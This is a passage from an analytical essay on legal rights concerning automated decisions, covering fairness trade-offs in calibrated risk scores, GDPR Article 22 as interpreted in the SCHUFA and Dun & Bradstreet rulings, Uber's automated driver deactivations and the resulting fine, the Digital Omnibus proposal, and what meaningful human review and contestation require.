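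Coglianese wants governments to design these systems thoughtfully, test and validate them, and audit them repeatedly. Those steps don't settle what "better" means when a system's decisions can be more accurate overall but worse for one group.

### What calibration leaves open

In statistics, calibration has a narrower meaning than Huq's. A score is calibrated if

P(outcome | score s) = s

for every score s. Among applicants with a score of 20 per cent, 20 per cent default, and among those with 60 per cent, 60 per cent do. This is a natural thing to ask of a lender, because it means that the scores can be taken at face value.

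Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a score above 50 per cent. Two groups of 1,000 people apply, and the scores are calibrated for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 20% risk, accepted | 500 | 800 |
| Applicants at 60% risk, refused | 500 | 200 |
| Good payers in the whole group | 600 | 720 |
| Good payers among those refused | 200 | 80 |
| Share of good payers refused | 33% | 11% |

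Good payers, the people who would repay, make up 80 per cent of those at low risk and 40 per cent of those at high risk. Group A has 400 good payers at low risk and 200 at high risk, while group B has 640 and 80. The lender applies one threshold to everyone and its scores are correct, yet a good payer in group A is three times as likely to be turned away as one in group B (a third are rejected, compared with a ninth).

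Better modelling might shrink this gap, but it generally can't remove it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or both groups default at the same rate. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score of people who will default is the same in both groups, and that the average score of people who will repay is also the same in both groups.

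The reason is algebraic. Let p be the share of a group that will default, x the average score of its defaulters and y the average score of its good payers. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its default rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If x and y are the same in both groups, then p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0. In the example, the default rate is 40 per cent in group A and 28 per cent in group B, and good payers have average scores of 33 and 24 per cent respectively.

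Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a related formula for decisions rather than scores. In lending terms it reads

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR is the share of good payers whom the lender refuses, PPV the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and FNR the share of defaulters whom the lender accepts. In the example, PPV is 0.6 for both groups. Group A has a default rate p of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.25, so its FPR is 33 per cent. Group B has a p of 0.28 and an FNR of 0.57, so its FPR is 11 per cent. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

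Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both races. Both findings were correct, which was possible because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones.

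*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that unequal error rates do not prove a decision is unfair, because they mostly reflect how risk is distributed in each group. It holds that fairness means applying the same standard to everyone. In the example, the lender could bring group A's error rate down to 11 per cent by accepting two-thirds of A's high-risk applicants, about 333 people, of whom about 200 would default. It would still refuse every applicant in group B with exactly the same risk.

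That is a strong reason not to equalise error rates automatically, but calibration alone is not enough. A lender could score people by group membership alone, giving everyone in group A 40 per cent and everyone in group B 28 per cent. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 35 per cent the lender would refuse all of group A, including 500 people whose real risk was 20 per cent. Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar point about redlining, the practice of denying credit by neighbourhood. The Finnish points system could have passed a calibration test in the same way.

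Even with a right to a calibrated decision, somebody must therefore still choose how to distribute the mistakes. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A human decision doesn't avoid this choice, because the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues applies to risk estimates whether a person or a machine produces them.

### Who could enforce it

Someone has to notice when a lender breaches such a right, and the person affected usually can't. Suppose an applicant with a 60 per cent predicted risk of default is certain that they would have repaid. Even if they are right, the score may be perfectly calibrated, because 40 per cent of people with that score do repay. Since the lender refused the loan, nobody can observe whether this applicant would have repaid.

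Among 100 borrowers with a true default risk of 60 per cent, chance alone can easily move the default rate by ten percentage points in either direction. An auditor therefore needs at least 100 borrowers for each score and each group, and some lender must already have accepted them.

A fault in a risk score can be hard to detect, as it was with COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and Goel compared men and women in Broward County, Florida, whose COMPAS scores took no account of gender. Fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men with that score. A woman with a seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five, but she could not have discovered this from her own file.

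Overall totals can also hide a fault. The pymetrics models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign if the difference is statistically significant, so the overall figures looked acceptable. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions fell short of that standard for Black applicants, and about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

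The researchers could find this only because pymetrics gave them individual records under an agreement that barred the company from editing or vetoing the work. The records still lacked the race of about 60 per cent of applicants. Enforcing a right to a well-calibrated decision would require similar access, including data on race or gender that a company may not hold and applicants may not want to give. A regulator could demand the records, or the law could give independent researchers access to them, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

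Huq calls individuals an erratic safeguard and suggests frequent audits, which is in some tension with his description of the new right as one people could enforce in court. The two are compatible if an authority checks the systems on everyone's behalf, as inspectors do for food safety. Individuals would still be better placed than any auditor to spot false information about themselves, as Catherine Taylor was.

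## Which automated decisions European data protection law restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right applies whether or not the decision is accurate. There must be a decision, software alone must have made it, and its effects must be serious. If any of these conditions is not met, Article 22 does not entitle the person to a human decision, but the rest of the GDPR still applies.

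The main guidance on these conditions is WP251, which the European data protection authorities' joint working party adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. It does not bind the courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority on what EU law means, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

### Whether a score is a decision

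The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The working party distinguished decisions from profiling, since either can occur without the other. A speed camera system that issues fines automatically makes decisions without profiling drivers. A lender that estimates each customer's default risk is profiling, but it makes no decision about them if it uses the estimates only to calculate its total exposure. Cases where one company calculates a score and another acts on it are harder.

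In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the characteristics it used and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its business customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. When the commissioner declined to act, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

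German case law favoured SCHUFA. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice had held, under the earlier directive, that a score was not an automated decision if it only informed a person's final decision. The Wiesbaden court saw that this left a gap. SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 because it had not refused anyone. The bank might also fall outside it if an employee had formally approved the refusal. Even if the article did cover the bank, the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Wiesbaden court therefore asked the European Court of Justice whether the score itself could be the decision.

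On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that a person will pay their debts and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them. The Court read "decision" broadly, to cover many kinds of act that affect a person, including the calculation of such a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. On its effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a bad score led to the refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case, although a good score did not guarantee approval.

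This closed the gap by moving the decision back to the company that knows how the score works. A bank employee's involvement no longer changes the agency's position, because no human took part in calculating the score. But the Court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score clearly does, since those were the facts of the case. A bank that considers the score alongside income and savings, and lends to many people with poor scores, probably does not. The same SCHUFA score could therefore be a restricted decision when sold to the first bank and ordinary information when sold to the second. The agency's legal duties depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not be able to observe.

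### Software alone

People design every system, so the working party took "based solely on automated processing" to mean that no human had a real influence on the outcome in the particular case. Human involvement has to be meaningful, and the working party warned organisations against fabricating it. If an employee routinely applies a computer's profiles to people and never changes a result, the decision is still solely automated.

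The Finnish regulator found that Article 22 applied to Svea Ekonomi's online credit service. The article would not normally cover German building finance, where bank employees check each application before the bank commits itself. After the SCHUFA judgment, it could still apply to a score from outside the bank if a poor score practically decided the application before an employee reviewed it.

### Serious effects

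A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The working party's examples include cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing entry to a country. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to identify. The working party looked for decisions that substantially affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a long-lasting impact or, at worst, exclude or discriminate against people. It thought decisions about credit, jobs, health care and university admission could qualify.

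Most targeted advertising falls outside Article 22. The working party's example was an online fashion advert aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. It thought that advertising could fall under the article if the advertiser exploited a person's known weakness, for instance by repeatedly showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. Whether Article 22 covers a technique can therefore depend on the person it targets.

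Courts have disagreed about which automated decisions in platform work the law restricts. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers did not affect drivers seriously enough to be restricted. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that it did, because the matching influences what drivers earn. No single match matters much to a driver, so the result depends on whether a court considers one ride or all of them together, which the GDPR does not specify.

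### Three exceptions and a stricter rule

An organisation may make a solely automated decision with serious effects if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception covers decisions "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract". The working party read "necessary" strictly, so automation does not qualify if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal, even if automation is the cheapest or most convenient option. The working party accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to remove the unsuitable ones. A lender with a few dozen applications a week and two loan officers would find it much harder to argue that it needs automation.

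The exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A credit agency usually has no contract with the people it scores. The words "a data controller" arguably allow the agency to rely on the bank's contract, but it would still have to show that its score was necessary for that contract.

The second exception applies where EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. A GDPR recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's earlier provision on credit scoring was compatible with the GDPR. The Court of Justice left that court to decide whether the provision could authorise SCHUFA's scores. Germany's new scoring law is meant to resolve this problem.

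The person must consent expressly and freely. Someone who can get a loan only by ticking a box that accepts an automated decision has little choice, so relying on consent is safest for organisations that also offer a decision by a human.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must offer human intervention and let the person state their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards, which may be different.

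The rules are stricter for the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. An organisation may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have suitable safeguards. Needing the data for a contract is not enough, so a bank could not, for example, justify using a customer's cancer treatment in an automated loan decision by arguing that it needed the information to agree the loan.

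The rule can also cover conclusions drawn from ordinary data. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a case about officials' public declarations of interests, that a partner's name counts as sensitive data if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. By this reasoning, a model that infers illness from payments to a clinic would be using health data. It is less clear whether the rule covers the Finnish points system, because gender, age and mother tongue are not special categories, although mother tongue may sometimes reveal ethnic origin.

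### The fine against Uber

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is for decisions made without human involvement. On 21 August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

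The case began in France, where a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took the complaints of 171 drivers to CNIL, the French regulator. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the AP investigated. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that the AP worked with CNIL throughout and agreed the final decision with other European authorities. The same complaints had already led to Dutch fines of 10 million euros over drivers' privacy rights and 290 million euros over transfers of their data to the United States.

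The EDPB and Rijo both date the conduct to between 2018 and 2022, while Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, dates it from 2020. Gore-Langton's example of the suspected fraud is drivers taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare. The AP found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about how it made them. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." She did not object to Uber removing drivers for fraud, or to software that flags them.

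The GDPR caps fines for such infringements at 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about 44.5 billion euros, so the maximum was about 1.78 billion. The AP imposed a little under half of that. The only larger fine under the GDPR is the 1.2 billion euros imposed on Meta in 2023. The AP did not divide Uber's fine between its two findings, so it is not known how much was for the automated decisions.

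Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and considered the fine disproportionate. According to Gore-Langton, the company said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that automated systems alone no longer deactivate anyone permanently. The AP accepts that the infringements have stopped, which may help Uber argue for a smaller fine but does not show that deactivating drivers automatically before 2022 was lawful. Uber's statement also does not rule out temporary deactivations by software alone, which cost drivers income too.

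Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the EDPB noted that there was no final court decision. The appeal could change the amount or overturn the findings. The facts as the AP describes them easily satisfy the three conditions of Article 22, because the software closed the account, nobody checked, and the driver lost income. Any serious legal dispute is more likely to be about whether one of the exceptions applied.

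### A ban or a right to invoke

The AP spoke of a prohibition, but Huq reads the phrase "right not to be subject to" as an opt-out. His reading fits the article's place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object to data processing, which people have to exercise themselves.

The opt-out reading fits awkwardly with the rest of Article 22. If the restriction applied only when people objected, there would be little need for an exception for explicit consent, because anyone content with an automated decision could simply not object. The contract and consent exceptions would also change very little. People whose decisions fall under them can demand human intervention, and under an opt-out, people outside the exceptions would have to make much the same demand. The recital also describes automated decisions as allowed in the listed cases, which implies that they are otherwise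 forbidden. The working party read the article as a ban partly for these reasons.

The Court of Justice took the same view in the SCHUFA judgment, calling the article a prohibition in principle and saying that a person need not invoke an infringement individually. This largely settles the question for the current text, though the Court addressed it only briefly.

The difference is greatest for people who never complain. Suppose Uber's software deactivated a driver who assumed nothing could be done and found other work. If Article 22 were an opt-out, Uber would have infringed it only if it had ignored an objection from the driver. Under a ban, Uber infringed it when it closed the account. The AP could therefore penalise the whole practice without finding out which drivers had objected and when.

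However, someone still has to enforce a ban. The AP acted because 171 drivers complained and an organisation took up their case, and it announced the fine about four years after the conduct ended. The fine does not compensate the drivers. People who don't complain benefit from a ban mainly because companies fear that someone else will complain or that a regulator will inspect them unprompted.

### The Commission's attempt to rewrite Article 22

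On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws on data and technology. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes the package as part of a programme to simplify EU rules. The package included a new version of Article 22, which would allow a decision with serious effects to be "based solely on automated processing" only if one of the three existing exceptions applies.

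EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, objected in *Beyond Simplification* that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are logically equivalent, because a permission limited to three cases forbids all others. The new wording would even have removed the phrase on which the opt-out reading depends. The objection is stronger as a prediction about how courts would interpret the new wording, because they tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

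The proposed change to the contract exception mattered more. It would have let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Commission's draft recital, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), added that an organisation with several equally effective automated systems should choose the least intrusive.

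At present, if the lender's two loan officers could handle the applications, that counts against its claim that automation is necessary, but under the proposal it would not. The lender could let software refuse people, and applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards, because the Commission left that safeguard in place. For many commercial decisions, the ban would in practice have become a right to a review. Applicants who challenge refusals might notice little difference, apart from having to ask, but those who accept a refusal without question would lose the human check that the ban gives them.

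One argument for the change is that the working party's test is hard to apply. A company could have humans make almost any decision if it hired enough people, so under a strict reading the exception would almost never apply. Customers may also want a lender that offers instant decisions at low cost. But the Commission's wording would remove the comparison with human decision-makers altogether, when it could have said how much extra cost or delay a company must accept.

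The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, at first rejected the idea. Its compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted both the new Article 22 and the recital. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletions and recommended not reopening the matter.

The deletion lasted about two months. In April the Council's presidency circulated a new text with an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The note said that the text kept both "the structure of the prohibition" and the "rights-based nature" of Article 22, wording that supports both sides of the old dispute. The text also restored the recital on contracts, with the statement that software need not be the only possible way to make the decision. The draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gave people a right "not to be subject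 to" solely automated decisions, and kept the safeguards and the rule on sensitive data. Its recital repeated that a company may use software even if a human could make the decision.

This compromise would have kept the familiar form of Article 22 while loosening the exception most useful to businesses. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out that recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but are not binding as articles are. A court could in theory still read "necessary" strictly, but this would be difficult with a recital written specifically to exclude that reading.

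Member states did not adopt the presidency's compromise in June. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) attributes this to a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland, and says that some governments and companies wanted more deregulation. On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Public discussion of the agreement has focused on cookies, the definition of personal data and the training of AI. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers all three but does not mention Article 22.

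The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until that text takes effect, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016 and as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

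## What the human reviewer must do and what the person can demand

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists the minimum safeguards for solely automated decisions based on a contract or on consent: human intervention, a chance to express a point of view, and a right to contest the decision. Many later laws resemble it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions and found that 12 expressly let people ask a human to reconsider a decision. Article 22(3) does not specify what the human must do.

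### One applicant and the three safeguards

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of 5,000 euros. The lender's software estimates her risk of default at 7 per cent, above its threshold of 5 per cent, and refuses her within seconds. Her file shows a missed payment from last year, but she paid on time and a shop recorded it wrongly. The lender relies on the contract exception, so she can use all three safeguards.

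Human intervention must come from "the controller", so the lender has to provide someone who acts on its behalf. The arrangement can be simple. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of an insurer with a phone line where customers can ask a human to reconsider an automated decision. But calling doesn't help a loan applicant if the person who answers can only read her score back to her. If the score came from a credit agency, the applicant may have to approach both the agency and the lender, because the lender's employee may be unable to correct the score and the agency can't grant the loan.

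The lender needs to give her a way to express her point of view, and someone has to take it into account. She can do this without alleging a mistake, for example by explaining that she has changed jobs and now earns more.

When she contests the decision, she claims that the refusal was wrong and asks the lender to change it. The lender then has to address that claim, here by looking at her receipt, disregarding the false entry and deciding again. Article 22(3) doesn't prescribe these steps or list the grounds on which a lender must change its decision. It also doesn't entitle her to the loan, so an employee who accepts the receipt and still finds good reason to refuse her has respected her rights.

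If an employee confirms the score without reconsidering the decision, the lender has not provided the required human review. Having the employee approve refusals at an earlier stage without reading them doesn't help the lender either, because those decisions are still solely automated.

The applicant can't easily tell which kind of employee handled her case, because both send the same letter. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision, and that it is still unclear how much human involvement Article 22 requires. The conditions in which the employee worked are easier to check.

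### The conditions for a meaningful review

The working party of European data protection authorities expected a reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

A reviewer who sees only "7 per cent, refuse" can do little but repeat the refusal. This applicant's reviewer needs the payment record, her receipt and some idea of how much the missed payment counted towards the decision.

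The reviewer must understand what the score measures and where it tends to go wrong, and know enough about lending to judge what the receipt proves.

**Time.** An employee who reviews 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is not enough to read a few months of bank statements.

**Authority.** The reviewer must be able to grant the loan despite the score. If the lender counts every departure from the score as a mistake when it appraises staff, its reviewers lack this authority in practice.

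**A record of departures.** This record shows how often reviewers have changed the software's decisions, whereas the other conditions cover only what reviewers could do. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 per cent of the refusals that go to review, and reviewers catch half of those errors. They would change 2.5 per cent of refusals, or about five in every 200. The chance that they would change none in 200 is 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A lender with no changes in 200 reviews therefore has either unusually good software or reviewers who are not really checking. But many changes don't prove that the reviews are good, since a careless reviewer can overturn refusals that were correct.

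In a report of 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, according to Crick (2026), *Human rights in the loop*. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

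Independence is hard to achieve because a reviewer with full authority can still defer to the automated score, a tendency known as automation bias. A lender could reduce this risk by having the reviewer assess the file before seeing the score, but that would take longer and remove much of the saving from automation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) makes recommendations to the government, so its standard is not yet law.

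### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that humans had made the decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and a specialised team in Krakow then investigated under internal protocols. Two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, according to the law firm De Clercq. The district court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

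On paper, Uber's process met much of the test, because the employees were specialists who could look beyond the software's signal and rule out fraud. The Court of Appeal wanted evidence that they had done so, and found that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases in support of the drivers, quotes this finding in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023). Uber had also not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the employees had contacted a driver after a temporary block and made their decision after a conversation.

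The court therefore held that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated. It reached a different conclusion about the fourth because Uber had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*).

An interview is imperfect evidence of a real review, because the interviewer may already have decided. But it gives the interviewer information that the software did not have, and the other three drivers had no chance to answer the accusation. The judgment means that a company that wants to rely on human involvement has to produce evidence of it, which is reasonable because the company keeps the records and the driver never sees them. The judgment does not prove that the team in Krakow never examined the three drivers' files.

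In TaxiPoint's *Uber adamant 'meaningful human review' exists*, Uber said the rulings concerned only a few UK drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances. The Dutch regulator's 2026 fine, which followed complaints from drivers in France, suggests the problem was wider.

The Court of Appeal also ordered Uber to explain the decisions. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and owed 584,000 euros in penalties, at 4,000 euros a day for 146 days. The drivers' union ADCU wrote in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied more detail about the human review by its employees in Krakow, but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors behind it.

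The Court of Appeal had set a standard for such explanations. Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three rulings, that in the deactivation case Uber had to disclose the factors it considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level. In the Ola case, the court said the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Both companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court found it neither necessary nor proportionate to withhold everything when they could disclose part.

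### The explanation a person needs

An Austrian case shows how hard it is to contest a decision without an explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed indicated very good credit. The refusal contradicted what the agency had told her, and CK could not tell which data had counted against her.

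In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people express their view and contest the decision. The court interpreted the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining.

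An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice, however, held that a complex formula, or a description of every step, would not be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that, for profiling, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

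Suppose the lender considering the woman's application for a 5,000-euro loan uses logistic regression. Her default risk of 7 per cent then corresponds to a sum of z = ln(0.07/0.93), or about −2.59. If the missed payment added 0.6 to that sum, then without it z would be −3.19 and her risk would be 1/(1 + e³·¹⁹), or about 4 per cent, which is below the threshold. The lender doesn't have to show her this arithmetic. It can tell her that it would have accepted her application without the missed payment, and she will know to send the receipt.

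If the lender tells her only that her score was too low, she might send recent payslips instead. They will make no difference if the model doesn't use income, and the reviewer will have no particular reason to question the payment record. She will have stated her view and a human will have considered it, but the mistake will remain.

This kind of explanation is less useful to someone who disputes the rule itself. If her address had added the 0.6, she would learn that she could have had the loan by living elsewhere. But she would need data about other borrowers to judge whether the lender had good reason to use addresses.

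Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further information to protect a trade secret, and Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would reveal one. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores the expert wanted CK to have.

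This arrangement stops companies from deciding for themselves what they can keep secret, and lets someone with access to the real method check whether an explanation is true. It also makes the right slow and expensive to use. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had infringed CK's right to information, but the Court of Justice didn't settle what that right meant until more than five years later. Cases can move faster now that the law is clearer. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information, according to Rijo.

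### What SCHUFA has to explain

Shortly before Germany's highest civil court ruled on the matter, Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that the country's civil courts had mostly carried on as before. In one of the exceptions, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria held in April 2025 that SCHUFA had to explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy did not excuse it from doing so.

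On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice decided four cases in which consumers had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores. The court set aside the judgments against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden, so SCHUFA formally won all four appeals. But the written reasons largely favour consumers, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026).

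SCHUFA had written to the claimants in 2023, listing the scores it had sent to other companies and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of their credit history. It did not explain how the ratings combined into a score. A consumer with a poor rating for recent credit applications and a good one for past payments could not tell which had affected the score more. The Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. SCHUFA can't refuse merely by calling its method a business secret.

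This duty applies only if the score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with the person, which follows from the EU Court's first SCHUFA judgment. The consumer must make a case about how a bank uses scores, although the bank has that information. The Federal Court of Justice eased this burden, naming six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers. It also questioned whether the duty covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The Dresden court must now examine each score separately, and the claimants must reword two requests that the judges found too vague.

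### Whether contesting matters more than the human

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside rules for AI systems as a whole. They classify designs for this right by whether the law sets precise rules or general standards, and by whether it emphasises procedure or substantive rights. A precise procedural rule might give a lender 14 days to answer a complaint, while a substantive right might oblige it to withdraw any refusal based on false data. Article 22(3) is mostly a general procedural standard under this scheme.

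If due process is the model, people's protection is the chance to answer the case against them, and a human's presence matters only to the extent that it gives them that chance. The Uber judgment supports this. The company said that two employees had approved each deactivation, but the three drivers had no opportunity to reply, and the court gave the employees' involvement little weight. Uber had interviewed another driver, whom the court treated differently.

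A program could correct some errors without a human. It could accept the loan applicant's receipt, confirm it with the shop, delete the missed payment and recalculate her risk. She would have her loan within minutes, probably sooner than if she waited for an employee.

A human is harder to replace when a borrower admits missing a payment but explains that she was in hospital. The scoring model may have no input for this information, so someone has to judge whether it justifies an exception. Newer software can read her explanation and make a recommendation, but the lender would still have to give that software the authority to depart from the score and make it independent enough not to repeat the original model's mistakes. Contesting a decision depends on a decision-maker who can change it, and at present that is usually a person.

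A right to contest also does little for people who never complain, and it suits a single serious decision better than a stream of small ones. An Uber driver, for example, could not sensibly contest every ride that the software offers to somebody else. A Dutch collective action instead challenges Uber's automated systems for pay and ride allocation as a whole, according to the claims published by Rechtspraak.

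In the UK, people can demand information about a significant decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision only if software alone made it. Samiul Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced the result. (He is not the Huq who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*.) The GDPR has the same gap. If an employee had properly considered the loan application before the lender refused it, the applicant could still have had the false payment record corrected under the GDPR's general rules, but Article 22(3) would not have let her contest the refusal.

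The fourth Uber driver was in this position. The interview made human intervention plausible, which weakened the driver's claim to an explanation, and the court did not find that Uber had wrongly refused one. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. He prefers the view of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. The Court of Justice's 2025 judgment did not go that far, since it dealt only with decisions under Article 22.

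## Other legal designs: opt-outs, appeals and duties of oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR makes a human decision the default, and an organisation can let software decide alone only under one of three exceptions. Several later laws start from a different default. The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in February 2026. In California, rules from the privacy regulator and a separate law for employers both start to apply in 2027. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process to limit how judges can use a risk score. The EU has also added the AI Act, which places duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems.

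| Law | Default | Who must act | When a human enters |
|---|---|---|---|
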